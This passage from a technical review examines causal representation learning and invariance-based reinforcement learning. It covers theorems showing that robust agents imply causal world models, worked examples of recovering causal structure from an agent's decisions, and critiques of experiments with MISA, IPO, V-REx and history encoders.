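The third method, CITRIS, scored 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data for matching each learned variable to the right causal variable, where 1 is perfect. Its score for the strongest wrong match, which should be close to 0, was above 0.6 in both cases. Since CITRIS also failed without real-world noise, noise cannot be the main explanation. However, Gamella and colleagues left out one step of the original experiments, which was to choose between trained models using the true variables. A user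 with real data would not have those variables.

The two angles may be an unusually hard test, because the amount of light that reaches the camera depends on the difference between them, and only a faint halo around the edge of the image reveals each one separately. However, an ordinary network trained with the true values as labels could recover all five variables from the images, so the images did contain the information.

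Gamella and colleagues checked their code on the original artificial data sets, consulted the developers of two of the methods and tried many settings, but they could not rule out that another network design or more data would have helped multiview CRL and CITRIS. Because they set the causal relations between the five inputs themselves, the experiment tested only how well the methods work with real sensors, and not whether real causal structures satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

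### Whether a robust agent needs a causal model

These failures matter more because agents cannot achieve a demanding kind of generalisation without causal knowledge, as Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

In the theorem's setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision D. The utility U depends on D and on other variables in the world. The agent's regret is the best possible expected utility minus the expected utility it achieves. The theorem applies to agents whose regret is at most δ after every shift in a large family.

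The family of shifts consists of local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention applies a fixed function to a variable, for example by setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random with given probabilities. The family also includes shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs. The utility function stays the same under every shift. The best policy must depend on how the variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent could ignore the shifts.

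If δ = 0, then for almost all such tasks the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the ancestors of the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as one in which some variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

### How to extract the model from the agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for inferring the causal model by observing when the agent changes its decision. The procedure requires knowing the relevant variables and the agent's utility function.

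Suppose a visitor to an office is deciding whether to bring a jumper. The heating is on or off, and the window is open or closed. The visitor sees neither but knows about any intervention. The invented numbers in the table show how much better off the visitor is with a jumper than without one.

| | Window open | Window closed |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | +3 | −1 |
| Heating off | +5 | +2 |

An analyst wants to know the probability p that the window is open when somebody fixes the heating at "on". The average benefit of a jumper is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

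The analyst now asks what the visitor would do under a mixture. With probability q, somebody only turns the heating on. Otherwise, they also close the window, and the jumper's benefit is −1. The average benefit is q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1. The visitor should therefore switch from leaving the jumper at home to bringing it when q reaches 1/(4p). If the switch happens at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.5.

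The same calculation works for the other interventions, always mixed with "heating on, window closed".

| What somebody fixes | Value of q at which the visitor switches | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | 0.50 | The window is open 50% of the time |
| Heating off | 0.30 | The window is open 10% of the time |
| Window open | 0.20 | The heating is on 50% of the time |
| Window closed | 0.67 | The heating is on 50% of the time |

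Changing the heating affects the window, but not vice versa, so the heating is the cause. The analyst has worked this out without observing either.

Real agents make mistakes, which makes the switching points less precise. If the visitor's regret can be as high as 0.1, the analyst can conclude only that the window is open between 45 and 56 per cent of the time with the heating on, and between 0 and 22 per cent with it off. These ranges don't overlap, so the causal link is still certain. If the regret can be as high as 0.3, the ranges overlap and the analyst can't be sure there is a link. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, for small δ the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the procedure may miss weak causal links but never adds false ones.

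*Robust agents learn causal world models* also tests the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The procedure found the direction of causation in about 90 per cent of tasks when the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. Guessing would have been right half the time. Instead of using neural networks as agents, the researchers calculated the best decision and chose at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. The test shows that the procedure tolerates mistakes, but not that any trained agent meets the condition.

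### The restriction to decisions without side effects

The theorem covers only tasks where the decision does not influence any other variable that affects the utility. Classification is an example, because labelling a picture as a cow does not change what the picture shows. The restriction excludes most of reinforcement learning. In the T-Maze, for instance, the agent's moves determine its location, which affects the reward.

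In the office example, the restriction rules out people opening the window whenever they see a visitor with a jumper. If they did, the probability of an open window would differ with the jumper and without it, and a single switching point could not determine both probabilities. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such tasks and write that the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove the extension.

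Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about new goals, rather than new environments, for tasks in which actions do change the state. The agent sees the full state, can eventually reach any state from any other, and receives instructions such as "reach state A, then state B" or "reach either state A or state B". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate.

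Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The procedure again relies on either-or choices. For example, an agent that will try an action n times can be asked to choose between two goals: getting a certain result at most k times, or getting it more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice changes at a value of k close to nP, where P is the probability of that result on each try. Dividing this value by n gives an estimate of P, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

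For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent has a maximum error of 0.07 at depth 1,001. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is almost five times that probability, so an agent can meet the condition without learning how often the event happens.

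Richens, Abel and colleagues also show that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action does not need a model. Such an agent can be optimal even though its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random task with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth the agents could handle.

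The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not cover policies that have to remember their history because they see only part of the state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to partially observed tasks. They show that an agent must encode a model that predicts its observations if it is optimal for a rich enough set of goals and the task can be restarted so that the same history can occur again.

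### New goals require less causal knowledge than new environments

The two theorems concern different kinds of model. A transition model predicts the next state after each action, but it need not represent how variables within a state affect one another. In the office, an agent could plan perfectly if it knew how often each combination of heating and window follows each of its actions. It would not need to know whether the heating affects the window or the other way round. If somebody might jam the window shut, however, the agent would need to know this too.

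Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. So an agent that follows many different instructions well may still fail when a mechanism changes.

### What the theorems imply for training

Richens and Everitt argue that their result justifies causal representation learning, because an agent cannot be robust to a large set of shifts without learning a causal model. A robust agent learns a causal model in the sense that its behaviour across all the shifts determines one, but the model need not be a separate part of the agent's network.

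The theorem covers any agent that ends up with a good policy in each environment, including one that relearns the task by trial and error every time, so the agent does not need to have the model before the shift. An agent that relearns the task gets much of the causal information from the new data. The result is more informative about agents that must act well immediately, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment.

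The theorem also implies that a training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts only if its training data and assumptions determine the causal graph. Data from one environment usually do not, as the problem of telling cause from effect shows. A network trained only on such data therefore needs further assumptions to have this guarantee, whatever its size. Agents that face only a few kinds of shift may need much less causal knowledge.

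Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to calculate a good policy after any known shift. If the model's errors are small, the regret is at most proportional to them. But this assumes that somebody already has the model and uses it to work out the best decision. It does not follow that a network trained to produce causal variables will have an accurate model, and the light tunnel experiments suggest that current methods often do not produce one.

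A policy that has the right variables may not use them. In the Frozen T-Maze, the PPO agents received the signal and the location as separate inputs, so they had no causal variables left to discover, but they still learned to ignore the signal.

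## Reinforcement learning experiments with invariant representations

Researchers were training agents on invariant representations in 2020, before most of the theorems about causal variables and robust agents had been proved. Zhang and colleagues used ICP to decide what an agent's representation should keep. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) turned the game version of IRM into a method for training policies. Both groups trained agents on a few versions of a task and tested them on unseen versions.

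### The block MDP and its assumptions

A block MDP has a finite set of hidden states s, a finite set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a reward function. The agent sees only an observation x, which an emission function q(x | s) generates from the hidden state. Environments differ only in their emission functions, written qₑ for environment e. For a dishwashing robot, the hidden state is where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and each kitchen's emission function generates observations that include that kitchen's wallpaper.

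Zhang and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- Each observation can come from only one hidden state, even if it appears in several environments.
- The variables in an observation affect one another only from one time step to the next, never within a step.
- Each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable. An appendix adds that this variable must not be an ancestor of the reward.

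The first assumption means the agent needs no memory. If the assumption fails, there may be no good enough encoder of single observations. Suppose the same picture comes from a state worth 0 in one kitchen and a state worth 10 in another. If both are equally common, any single estimate of the picture's value is wrong by at least 5 on average. Zhang and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this kind of error.

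They also consider a relaxed version in which the irrelevant variables have their own dynamics, which can differ between environments. For example, the television might show football in one kitchen and the news in another, as long as what it shows doesn't affect the reward.

### From the reward's parents to its ancestors

In CartPole, the reward's parents are position and angle, but the return also depends on the velocities of the cart and pole. Without the velocities, a pole that is swinging back upright looks the same as one that is falling.

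Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping all the reward's ancestors solves this problem. Every parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor, so the next values of these variables depend only on their current values and the action. The environments differ only in variables outside this set, so the same representation is Markov in all of them.

Their method is called MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction. The linear version finds the ancestors by applying ICP repeatedly to stored data that record which environment each transition came from. In CartPole, it would work as follows:

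1. Run ICP with the reward as the target. This should return the cart's position and the pole's angle.
2. Run ICP again with the next value of each of these variables as the target. This should add the two velocities.
3. Do the same for each newly found variable, and stop when nothing new appears.

The printed pseudocode has an error that would make it stop after the first step. It adds variables to the set as soon as it finds them, then skips any variable already in the set.

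Each run of ICP uses a significance level of α/n, where n is the number of observed variables, to allow for the repeated tests. The method takes a lot of computation because every run may have to test every subset of the variables.

ICP's guarantee covers only false inclusions. Omissions are more dangerous here, because a representation that leaves out a relevant variable is no longer Markov. If ICP misses a parent of the reward, the algorithm may also never search for that parent's causes.

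The assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. In a block MDP, if the data come from the same starting states and the same policy acting on the hidden state, the reward has the same distribution in every environment. The empty set then passes the invariance test, so ICP returns no variables. Zhang and colleagues' result on finding all the ancestors relies on the conditions of Peters and colleagues, such as separate interventions on every variable except the target. But interventions on the ancestors change the dynamics of the hidden state, which a block MDP does not allow. ICP can still find the right variables in that case, as the appendix notes, but the representation is no longer a valid abstraction across all the environments together. Collecting data from different starting states or with different policies could provide the necessary variation without changing the dynamics.

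The linear experiment used a system with three variables. At each step, the new values of x₁ and x₂ were their previous values plus noise, and the new value of x₃ was the previous value of x₂ plus noise. Nothing depended on x₃. The three training environments changed the noise in every variable, including x₁ and x₂, which ICP should keep. The test environments set x₃ to new values.

MISA kept x₁ and x₂, and a linear model trained on them had no generalisation error. A model trained on all three variables did badly because regression on limited data gave x₃ a small weight by chance. At a weight of 0.01, setting x₃ to 1,000 shifts the prediction by 10. An irrelevant variable can therefore cause errors even if it had no useful correlation with the target in training.

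### An encoder that hides the environment

For images, where there is no list of candidate variables, Zhang and colleagues use neural networks. One encoder, φ, produces the representation that should be the same in every environment. A second encoder produces features specific to one environment, such as the background. A separate model predicts the next value of each set of features, and a decoder combines the two predictions to predict the next observation. The reward model uses only the output of φ.

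Nothing so far stops φ from storing the background as well. The researchers therefore add a classifier C that tries to tell from φ(x) which environment an observation came from. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the encoder to confuse it. The encoder's full objective is to minimise

J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ(x))),

where J_D is the error in predicting the next observation, J_R is the error in predicting the reward, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the classifier's output. The constants α_R and α_C set the importance of the last two terms. With two environments, H is highest when the classifier gives each a probability of 50 per cent.

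IRM requires the same final mapping to be best in every environment but allows the distribution of the features to differ between environments, whereas the classifier penalises any such difference. If a robot encounters mostly dirty plates in one kitchen and mostly clean ones in another, the dirtiness of the plates reveals the kitchen, so the penalty discourages φ from storing it. The linear version of MISA needs such variation to find the causes, while the nonlinear version works best without it.

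Some theory supports removing information about the environment from a policy's representation. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an upper bound on the difference between an agent's return on its training levels and its return on the full range of levels. The bound depends on how much information the policy's representation contains about which level the agent is in. A representation that discards everything contains no such information but is useless, so less information is better only if the agent also performs well.

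### What the error bounds do and do not guarantee

The best-known bound from Zhang and colleagues concerns a learned model of the dynamics. If the model's expected error is at most δ at every state of the original environment, its average error in a new one is at most

δ + 2LW,

where L limits how sharply the dynamics vary across the representation, and W is the distance between the distributions of encoded states in the two environments. With δ = 0.01, L = 1 and W = 0.5, the bound is 1.01, almost all of which comes from the distance. W is small if the encoder ignores whatever is new and the agent visits similar hidden states, but nobody can measure it before seeing the new environment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are difficult to guarantee in practice.

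They also argue that the total number of samples across environments can determine the learned model's accuracy, so the method needs fewer environments than general theories of learning across many tasks would suggest. This helps only if the environments differ in the right ways. In their counterexample, one irrelevant variable has the same value in every training environment. A representation that includes it meets all the conditions during training but fails when the variable starts to change. For example, if every training kitchen has white walls, more data from those kitchens won't show whether the robot ignores wall colour.

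Only the linear algorithm is guaranteed to find the causal variables. For the neural version, the bounds show how good a representation is if its errors are small, but they do not guarantee that training will find such a representation.

### Three tests of the learned encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested the neural version on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks. They ran each experiment with 10 random seeds and present the results as curves.

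The first test used images of Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged robot has to run forwards. The two training environments had different background colours, and the test used two new ones. MISA predicted what would happen next in the test more accurately than an ordinary model trained on the pooled data. It also did better than MISA trained on a single background, which had no second environment for comparison. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and the researchers found IRM "very brittle to tune in practice". This fits the supervised learning results, where IRM was also sensitive to its settings.

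In the second test, a network learned to imitate an expert from images taken at two camera angles, then predicted the expert's actions from a third angle. The error increased much more slowly with MISA than with the baselines, which trained on one or both angles without the invariance method. The test does not show whether the network could have kept the robot running, since small errors in the actions can accumulate.

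Only the third test used reinforcement learning to train a policy. The task was cartpole swing-up, where the agent has to swing a hanging pole upright. The agent received the physical state directly, a number identifying the environment, and a copy of one state variable multiplied by a factor. The factor was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. If the variable's true value is 0.4, its copy in the test environment is 1.2, and a policy that still treats the factor as 2 will act as if the true value were 0.6.

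The researchers also added noise to the original variable but not to the copy, so the copy was the more accurate input during training. The agent can therefore do better in training by relying on the copy, just as a classifier trained on Coloured MNIST can by relying on colour. In an appendix, they report that ordinary SAC failed even without the noise.

MISA had a far smaller generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance) than SAC trained on the pooled data or SAC with the IRM penalty on its value estimates. A small gap does not by itself show that a policy performs well, since a policy that fails everywhere has no gap. The test also involved a single added feature whose effect the researchers knew in advance.

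### Invariant policy optimisation

Sonar and colleagues apply the invariance condition to actions, so their method does not need to model the dynamics. Let Gᵉ be the expected total reward in environment e. Invariant policy optimisation (IPO) looks for a representation Φ and a policy π that

maximise Σₑ Gᵉ(π ∘ Φ),

subject to π being the best possible policy on top of Φ in every training environment.

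This is the IRM problem with reward in place of loss. Sonar and colleagues describe the goal as finding the "causes of successful actions". The environments must come from interventions that leave the best actions unchanged. Changing the colour of a key satisfies this condition, but changing the lock might not, because it could change which actions are best.

They solve the problem with the game of Ahuja and colleagues. Each environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on their average. PPO updates one policy at a time, keeping the others fixed, to increase the average policy's reward in that policy's environment. For continuous actions, the method averages the means and standard deviations of the action distributions. The game's equilibria correspond to invariant predictors, and under mild conditions the same result holds for policies.

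In two of the three experiments, Φ passed the observation through unchanged, because learning an encoder had not clearly helped in the first experiment. The policy networks themselves therefore had to learn to ignore the irrelevant inputs.

### The linear-quadratic task

The first experiment used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the agent is penalised for large states and large actions. The state and the action each consisted of 20 numbers. The agent observed a copy of the state, rotated the same way in every environment, along with up to 2,000 distractors. The distractors were also linear functions of the state, but these functions differed between environments.

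The table shows the average cost (lower is better) in a new environment with 1,000 distractors. The two-layer policy was a strong baseline because earlier research had found that the extra layer reduces reliance on distractors.

| Method | 2 training environments | 5 training environments | 10 training environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
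| IPO with unchanged inputs | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| IPO with a learned encoder | 71.3 | 53.9 | 45.3 |
| Best policy with access to the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO beat both baselines by much more than the variation between the 10 seeds. But with five training environments and 100 distractors, the two-layer policy had the lowest cost, at 36.3, compared with 42.5 and 38.5 for the two versions of IPO. With 2,000 distractors, the order reversed, with costs of 79.1 for the two-layer policy and 59.4 and 62.0 for the two versions of IPO.

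The objective itself can't explain IPO's advantage. With 1,000 distractors, the policy has 1,020 weights for each action, one per input. Acting optimally in one environment fixes 20 combinations of these weights, so 10 environments fix at most 200. It would take about 51 environments to make ignoring the distractors the only optimal policy. With fewer, infinitely many policies that use the distractors are also optimal in every training environment, and the IPO objective does not distinguish them from the right one. IPO's lower costs must therefore come at least partly from the way the game trains the policies.

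### Coloured keys and doors

In the second experiment, a robot in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green ones, and the test used grey keys. The reward for reaching the goal was close to 1, minus a small penalty for the time taken.

| Method | Red keys (training) | Green keys (training) | Grey keys (test) |
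|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across 10 seeds. With this much variation, a difference of 0.05 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. IPO's results did vary less between seeds.

Again, both methods had found policies that performed equally well in the two training environments, so the invariance condition gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Colour was not misleading in training either, since the best actions were the same for red and green keys. The software represents red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the test measures how a network's output changes when it is given a number outside its training range.

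In the third experiment, a simulated robot opened doors with a hook. The hinges had friction of 0 or 0.1 in training and between 1.1 and 1.5 in the test. At a friction of 1.1, PPO opened 96.6 per cent of the doors and IPO 99.0 per cent. At 1.5, PPO opened 78.2 per cent and IPO 81.0 per cent, with standard deviations of about 13 percentage points across five seeds.

How the robots opened the doors differed more clearly. The robot hooked the handle on all five seeds with IPO, while with PPO it pushed with the outside of the hook on three seeds, hooked the handle on one and mixed the two on the other. Pushing works at low friction but is less reliable at higher friction. The change in friction affects the dynamics and not the observations, so the experiment falls outside the block MDP setting.

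IPO's learning rate was half that of the comparison methods in both the key and the door experiments. Sonar and colleagues do not report results for PPO at the lower rate or for an average of several PPO policies. Either the lower rate or the averaging could produce some of IPO's benefits without comparing environments.

### Risk extrapolation in control tasks

V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments, has also been tested on a small scale in reinforcement learning. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) added spurious features to the observations in two DeepMind Control tasks, one with a walking robot and one with a finger that spins an object. They trained SAC agents 10 times on each task. Agents trained with the V-REx penalty did better than those trained with the IRM penalty or by ordinary training.

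The researchers chose the settings on a third task, cartpole swing-up, so the test is fairer than if they had tuned them on the tasks whose results they report.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* points out that reinforcement learning naturally produces two conditions that favour different methods. The input distribution changes as the policy changes, which should favour V-REx, while randomness can make the target noisier in some environments, which should favour IRM. Since V-REx did better, the researchers suggest that the first effect mattered more here. This is an interpretation, because they did not vary the two effects separately.

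### Treating policies as environments

*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has the design closest to the problem of policy confounding. In its theory, each policy that collects data counts as a separate environment. Changing the policy changes which states and actions occur, but not the rules of the task.

The method builds a different abstraction for each variable in the state. Two states count as equivalent for variable i if each action gives the same probabilities for that variable's next value. A representation that keeps only the parents of that next value is enough to predict it. For a walking robot, a model of the knee can leave out most of the arm. The learner can then predict what happens in new combinations of postures, as long as its training data included the relevant parts of each.

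In the linear version, ICP finds the parents of each variable by comparing data from several policies. Tomar and colleagues tested the idea on a system with three variables, each of which took one of 21 values and depended only on its own previous value. The standard approach estimated probabilities separately for each of the 9,261 complete states. The invariant approach needed to consider only 21 values for each variable, and it settled on the correct probability much sooner under all three policies. The standard approach would also have found the right answer with enough data, so the experiment shows that the invariant approach needs less data, not that it removes a lasting bias.

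The theory also assumes a finite constant C such that no policy can make any state-action pair more than C times as common as it is in the training data. The error bound grows in proportion to √C. Data from a settled policy can violate this assumption. In the Frozen T-Maze, the optimal policy never reaches the green goal after a purple signal, but other policies can, so no finite C exists for data from the optimal policy alone.

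The neural version drops the comparison of policies. It trains two models of the dynamics from different starting weights and on different samples. For a randomly chosen variable, it measures how similar each model's predictions are across samples, and it adds a penalty when these similarities differ between the two models. This can remove correlations that one model picked up by chance. But if a single policy produced all the data, both models can learn the same correlation from that policy's behaviour, and the penalty would not detect it.

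The tests of this version measured accuracy and return without a separate change of environment. On a simulated humanoid, it predicted better than a standard model with about 200,000 to 500,000 samples, but the difference disappeared with more data. Tomar and colleagues also added the penalty to an existing model-based method for learning policies. At 200,000 steps, the penalty gave a higher average return in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one version of the Cheetah task, where the model predicted five steps ahead, the return rose from 4,305 to 6,602. In one version of the Walker task, it fell from −242 to −768, although results on that task varied widely between seeds.

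### Later tests

Recent studies have used held-out tests, but some of these tests provide little evidence of whether a method can discover what is invariant. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues gave a CartPole agent eight extra inputs that indicated the best action during training and turned into noise in the test. Their method, CausalPPO, scored 500 in both conditions, while ordinary PPO scored 416 in training and 15 in the test.

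The researchers removed the misleading inputs from CausalPPO by hand. The experiment therefore shows how much a policy can gain from the right representation, and how badly PPO can fail without it, but not how to learn such a representation. With a heavier pole, CausalPPO scored 346 in training and PPO scored 490, so the removed inputs were useful while they remained reliable.

In another experiment from the same survey, agents trained on clean images and then adapted to images with visual distractions. Adaptation raised the average return from −43.0 to −13.1 in a car-racing task and from −1,227 to −1,101 in a pendulum task. The agents had trained on only one visual condition, so they could not identify invariant features by comparing conditions. The survey lists fine-tuning the whole network as a baseline but reports results only for its own method before and after adaptation. Any extra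 training on the new images might have helped as much.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has no causal component and instead rewards an agent for producing consistent, predictable trajectories. On Walker Stand, a task in which a simulated robot has to stay upright, the method coped better with spurious correlations than SAC and RPC (an earlier method that also favours simple policies). It was also more robust on average to small changes in the robots' mass. The Walker Stand comparison did not include MISA, IPO or V-REx, so it doesn't show which approach is better, but it does show that an agent can rely less on a misleading input without using invariance across labelled environments.

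### How the designs compare

The table summarises the experiments that tested agents or models under a new condition.

| Experiment | Training environments | Change in the test | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISA, Cheetah Run images | 2 | New background colours | Pooled training, IRM |
| MISA, cartpole swing-up | 2 | Larger factor on a copied variable | Pooled SAC, SAC with IRM |
| IPO, linear-quadratic task | 2 to 10 | New distractors | Gradient descent, two-layer policy |
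| IPO, coloured keys | 2 | New key colour | Pooled PPO |
| IPO, doors | 2 | Higher friction | Pooled PPO |
| CausalPPO, CartPole | 4 | Misleading inputs become noise | Ordinary PPO |

Most of these experiments used only two environments. Two can be enough if there is only one spurious feature and it differs clearly between them, as in the cartpole task, but this is much less convincing for images, which may contain many irrelevant features. The environments also need to differ enough. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when training environments are very similar, the IRMv1 penalty can fail to rule out a representation that depends on spurious features.

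The researchers knew which environment each observation came from because they had created the environments. A company with recordings from a hundred robots would have to decide how to divide them into environments, and a division that mixed the relevant conditions would hide the differences these methods rely on. CausalPPO also requires somebody to label each input as causal or spurious. Treating each policy as an environment makes the division easier, because a training system can record which policy produced each episode.

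The linear-quadratic task had the strongest baselines, including a method already known to ignore distractors fairly well. Most of the other experiments compared an invariance method with ordinary training on pooled data, and sometimes also with IRM. Pooled training on two environments is a weak baseline if the designer can easily generate many more backgrounds or key colours. IRM may also be a weak baseline when the researchers running the experiment found it difficult to tune.

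In most cases, the shift was also close to the kind the method was designed for. In cartpole, the copied variable's relation to the state changed between the training environments, which is the kind of evidence MISA needs. The door experiment is an exception, and its average improvement was small compared with the variation between seeds. Lyle (2022), one of the two lead researchers on MISA, warns in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that standard validation does not measure robustness to changes that the developer failed to foresee. The warning applies to these experiments too, since the same people chose both the training environments and the test.

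### Why these tests miss policy confounding

In the experiments with a misleading input, the researchers built the correlation into the observations. The copied variable in cartpole and the distractors in the linear-quadratic task track the state whatever actions the agent takes. But the correlation between location and signal in the Frozen T-Maze exists only while the agent follows its usual routes.

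Varying the scenery would not expose this second kind of correlation. Suppose an agent trains in two copies of the T-Maze with different wallpaper and learns the usual habit of choosing the goal by its own location alone. This policy is optimal in both copies, so it satisfies the IPO condition. Location also has the same distribution in both, so MISA's classifier cannot use it to tell them apart. The agent could pass a test with new wallpaper and still fail when ice pushed it onto the other path.

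A test for policy confounding has to measure out-of-trajectory generalisation, as the test with ice does. Tomar and colleagues' theory allows for training data from policies that differ enough to break the correlation. However, their neural method does not use the policy labels, and their tests did not force a trained agent off its usual path.

The block MDP assumption is a further obstacle in the T-Maze, because the agent's current location does not reveal the signal it saw at the start. An encoder that receives only the current observation cannot recover that signal, even if it ignores the wallpaper perfectly. Applying MISA there would require treating the whole history as the observation and learning which parts to remember.

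## Causal encoders of histories in partially observed tasks

The T-Maze requires memory, as POMDPs typically do, and Bareinboim and colleagues use the causal graph to explain why. Fixing the current observation and action leaves open paths from earlier events to later ones through the hidden state. Several methods therefore build a representation from the whole history and call it causal, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word. The experiments in these papers mostly test how well an agent learns a task, not whether it can handle situations that its own policy rarely reaches.

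### Grouping histories by the future they predict

The 2019 work by Zhang and colleagues on causal states puts two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. Almost no long history recurs, so nobody can check this by counting. The method approximates the groups in two stages:

1. A recurrent network compresses the history into a vector. Two further networks use the vector and the next action to predict the next observation and the reward.
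2. A clustering algorithm or a small extra network sorts the vectors into discrete states. With clustering, the researchers use as few states as they can without spoiling the predictions.

The second stage is useful because a recurrent network can give different vectors to histories that predict the same future. Discrete states also form a graph in which each combination of action and observation leads from one state to exactly one next state, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can plan a route.

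Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting one step ahead is enough, because training tests this prediction at every step of every stored episode. This argument works for the recurrent vector, which has to carry information forward to make good predictions later. It is less convincing for the discrete states. While the door is far away, histories with and without a key lead to the same prediction of the next observation, so the second stage could merge them and still match one-step predictions.

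The main experiments use two small mazes where the agent must fetch a key and then go through a door. The agent can't see whether it has the key. It receives 0.5 for the key, 1 for the door and −0.1 for each step. The table shows the average reward over 10 seeds, after 1,000 training episodes.

| What the agent uses | Maze 1 | Maze 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector, with DQN | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Discrete states, with DQN | 0.50 | −0.17 |
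| Discrete states, with a shortest-path planner | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| List of past observations, with DQN | −0.91 | 0.23 |
| Recurrent DQN trained only on rewards | −9.75 | −5.63 |
| True state, with DQN | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The recurrent DQN could in principle have learned to remember the key too, but it did not do so when trained on rewards alone. The planner's scores suggest that the discrete states retained information about the key in these mazes.

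In a 3D T-maze built in ViZDoom, where an intermittent signal showed which corner held the goal, the method learned faster than a recurrent DQN or DVRL, an earlier method that estimates the probabilities of the hidden states. The researchers left out the discrete states, which they had found unstable with images. They also tested the method on 10 Atari games in which each frame had a 50 per cent chance of being blank. It had the highest average score in seven, but its 95 per cent confidence interval was clearly separate from the runner-up's only in Centipede.

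These experiments all measure performance in the task the agent trained on. In Key2Door, for example, a simple test of changed behaviour would have been to put a trained agent next to the door without the key.

### Whether the groups are causal

In the formal definition, "everything that follows" includes the agent's future actions, so the groups depend on its policy. This can cause two kinds of error. If an agent never tries the door, histories with and without the key may lead to identical futures and end up in one group, which becomes useless once a new policy does try the door. If an agent turns left after seeing a red wall and right after a blue one, the definition puts the two histories in different groups because the agent's next move differs, even though the colour affects nothing else.

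The first error can't occur if the policy gives every action a nonzero probability after every history. The theorem that histories in the same group are bisimilar relies on this condition, because its proof compares what happens after any sequence of actions. The neural version avoids the second error by predicting the next observation for a given action. It reduces the first by including random actions in the training data, but it would still be vulnerable to policy confounding if trained on data from a settled policy.

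Whether the groups are causal depends on which cause is meant. da Costa Cunha and colleagues point out that, in a POMDP without hidden confounders, observing an action has the same consequences as imposing it. So if the agent chose its actions using only the recorded history, a network that predicts what follows each action also predicts the effect of that action.

The network can remember things that aren't causes, as the barometer example showed. The causes can be found only if the actions taken during training disturb all the relevant variables. In the two small mazes, the agent's moves change its position and whether it has the key, but not the layout, so the data can't show what would happen if the layout changed.

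### Keeping only what control needs

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, use a learned causal graph to remove details that do not affect the return, such as the kitchen television. They assume that the hidden state consists of several variables, each of which may affect the observation, the reward or the next values of some variables. Like MISA, the action-sufficient representation keeps the reward's ancestors, but because the variables are hidden, training has to find both them and the graph. In a driving game, the representation would keep the car's position and speed but drop clouds that affect only later clouds.

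A recurrent encoder turns the history of images, actions and rewards into a set of numbers, one for each assumed variable. The model learns a table of possible arrows between the variables, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary entries towards zero. Other terms in the objective train the model to reconstruct the current observation, predict the next one and model how the variables change. A final term selects the variables that carry information about the return.

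The selection rule, which comes from a theorem, keeps a variable if its current value provides information about the return beyond that in the latest two actions and the previous values of the selected variables. The theorem assumes that two variables are independent in the data only when the graph implies it. A variable that never changes violates this assumption. For example, once the T-Maze agent has seen the signal, the signal's current value adds nothing to its previous value, so the rule would wrongly reject it. The full objective might still keep the signal, because another term favours variables with a path to the reward in the learned graph.

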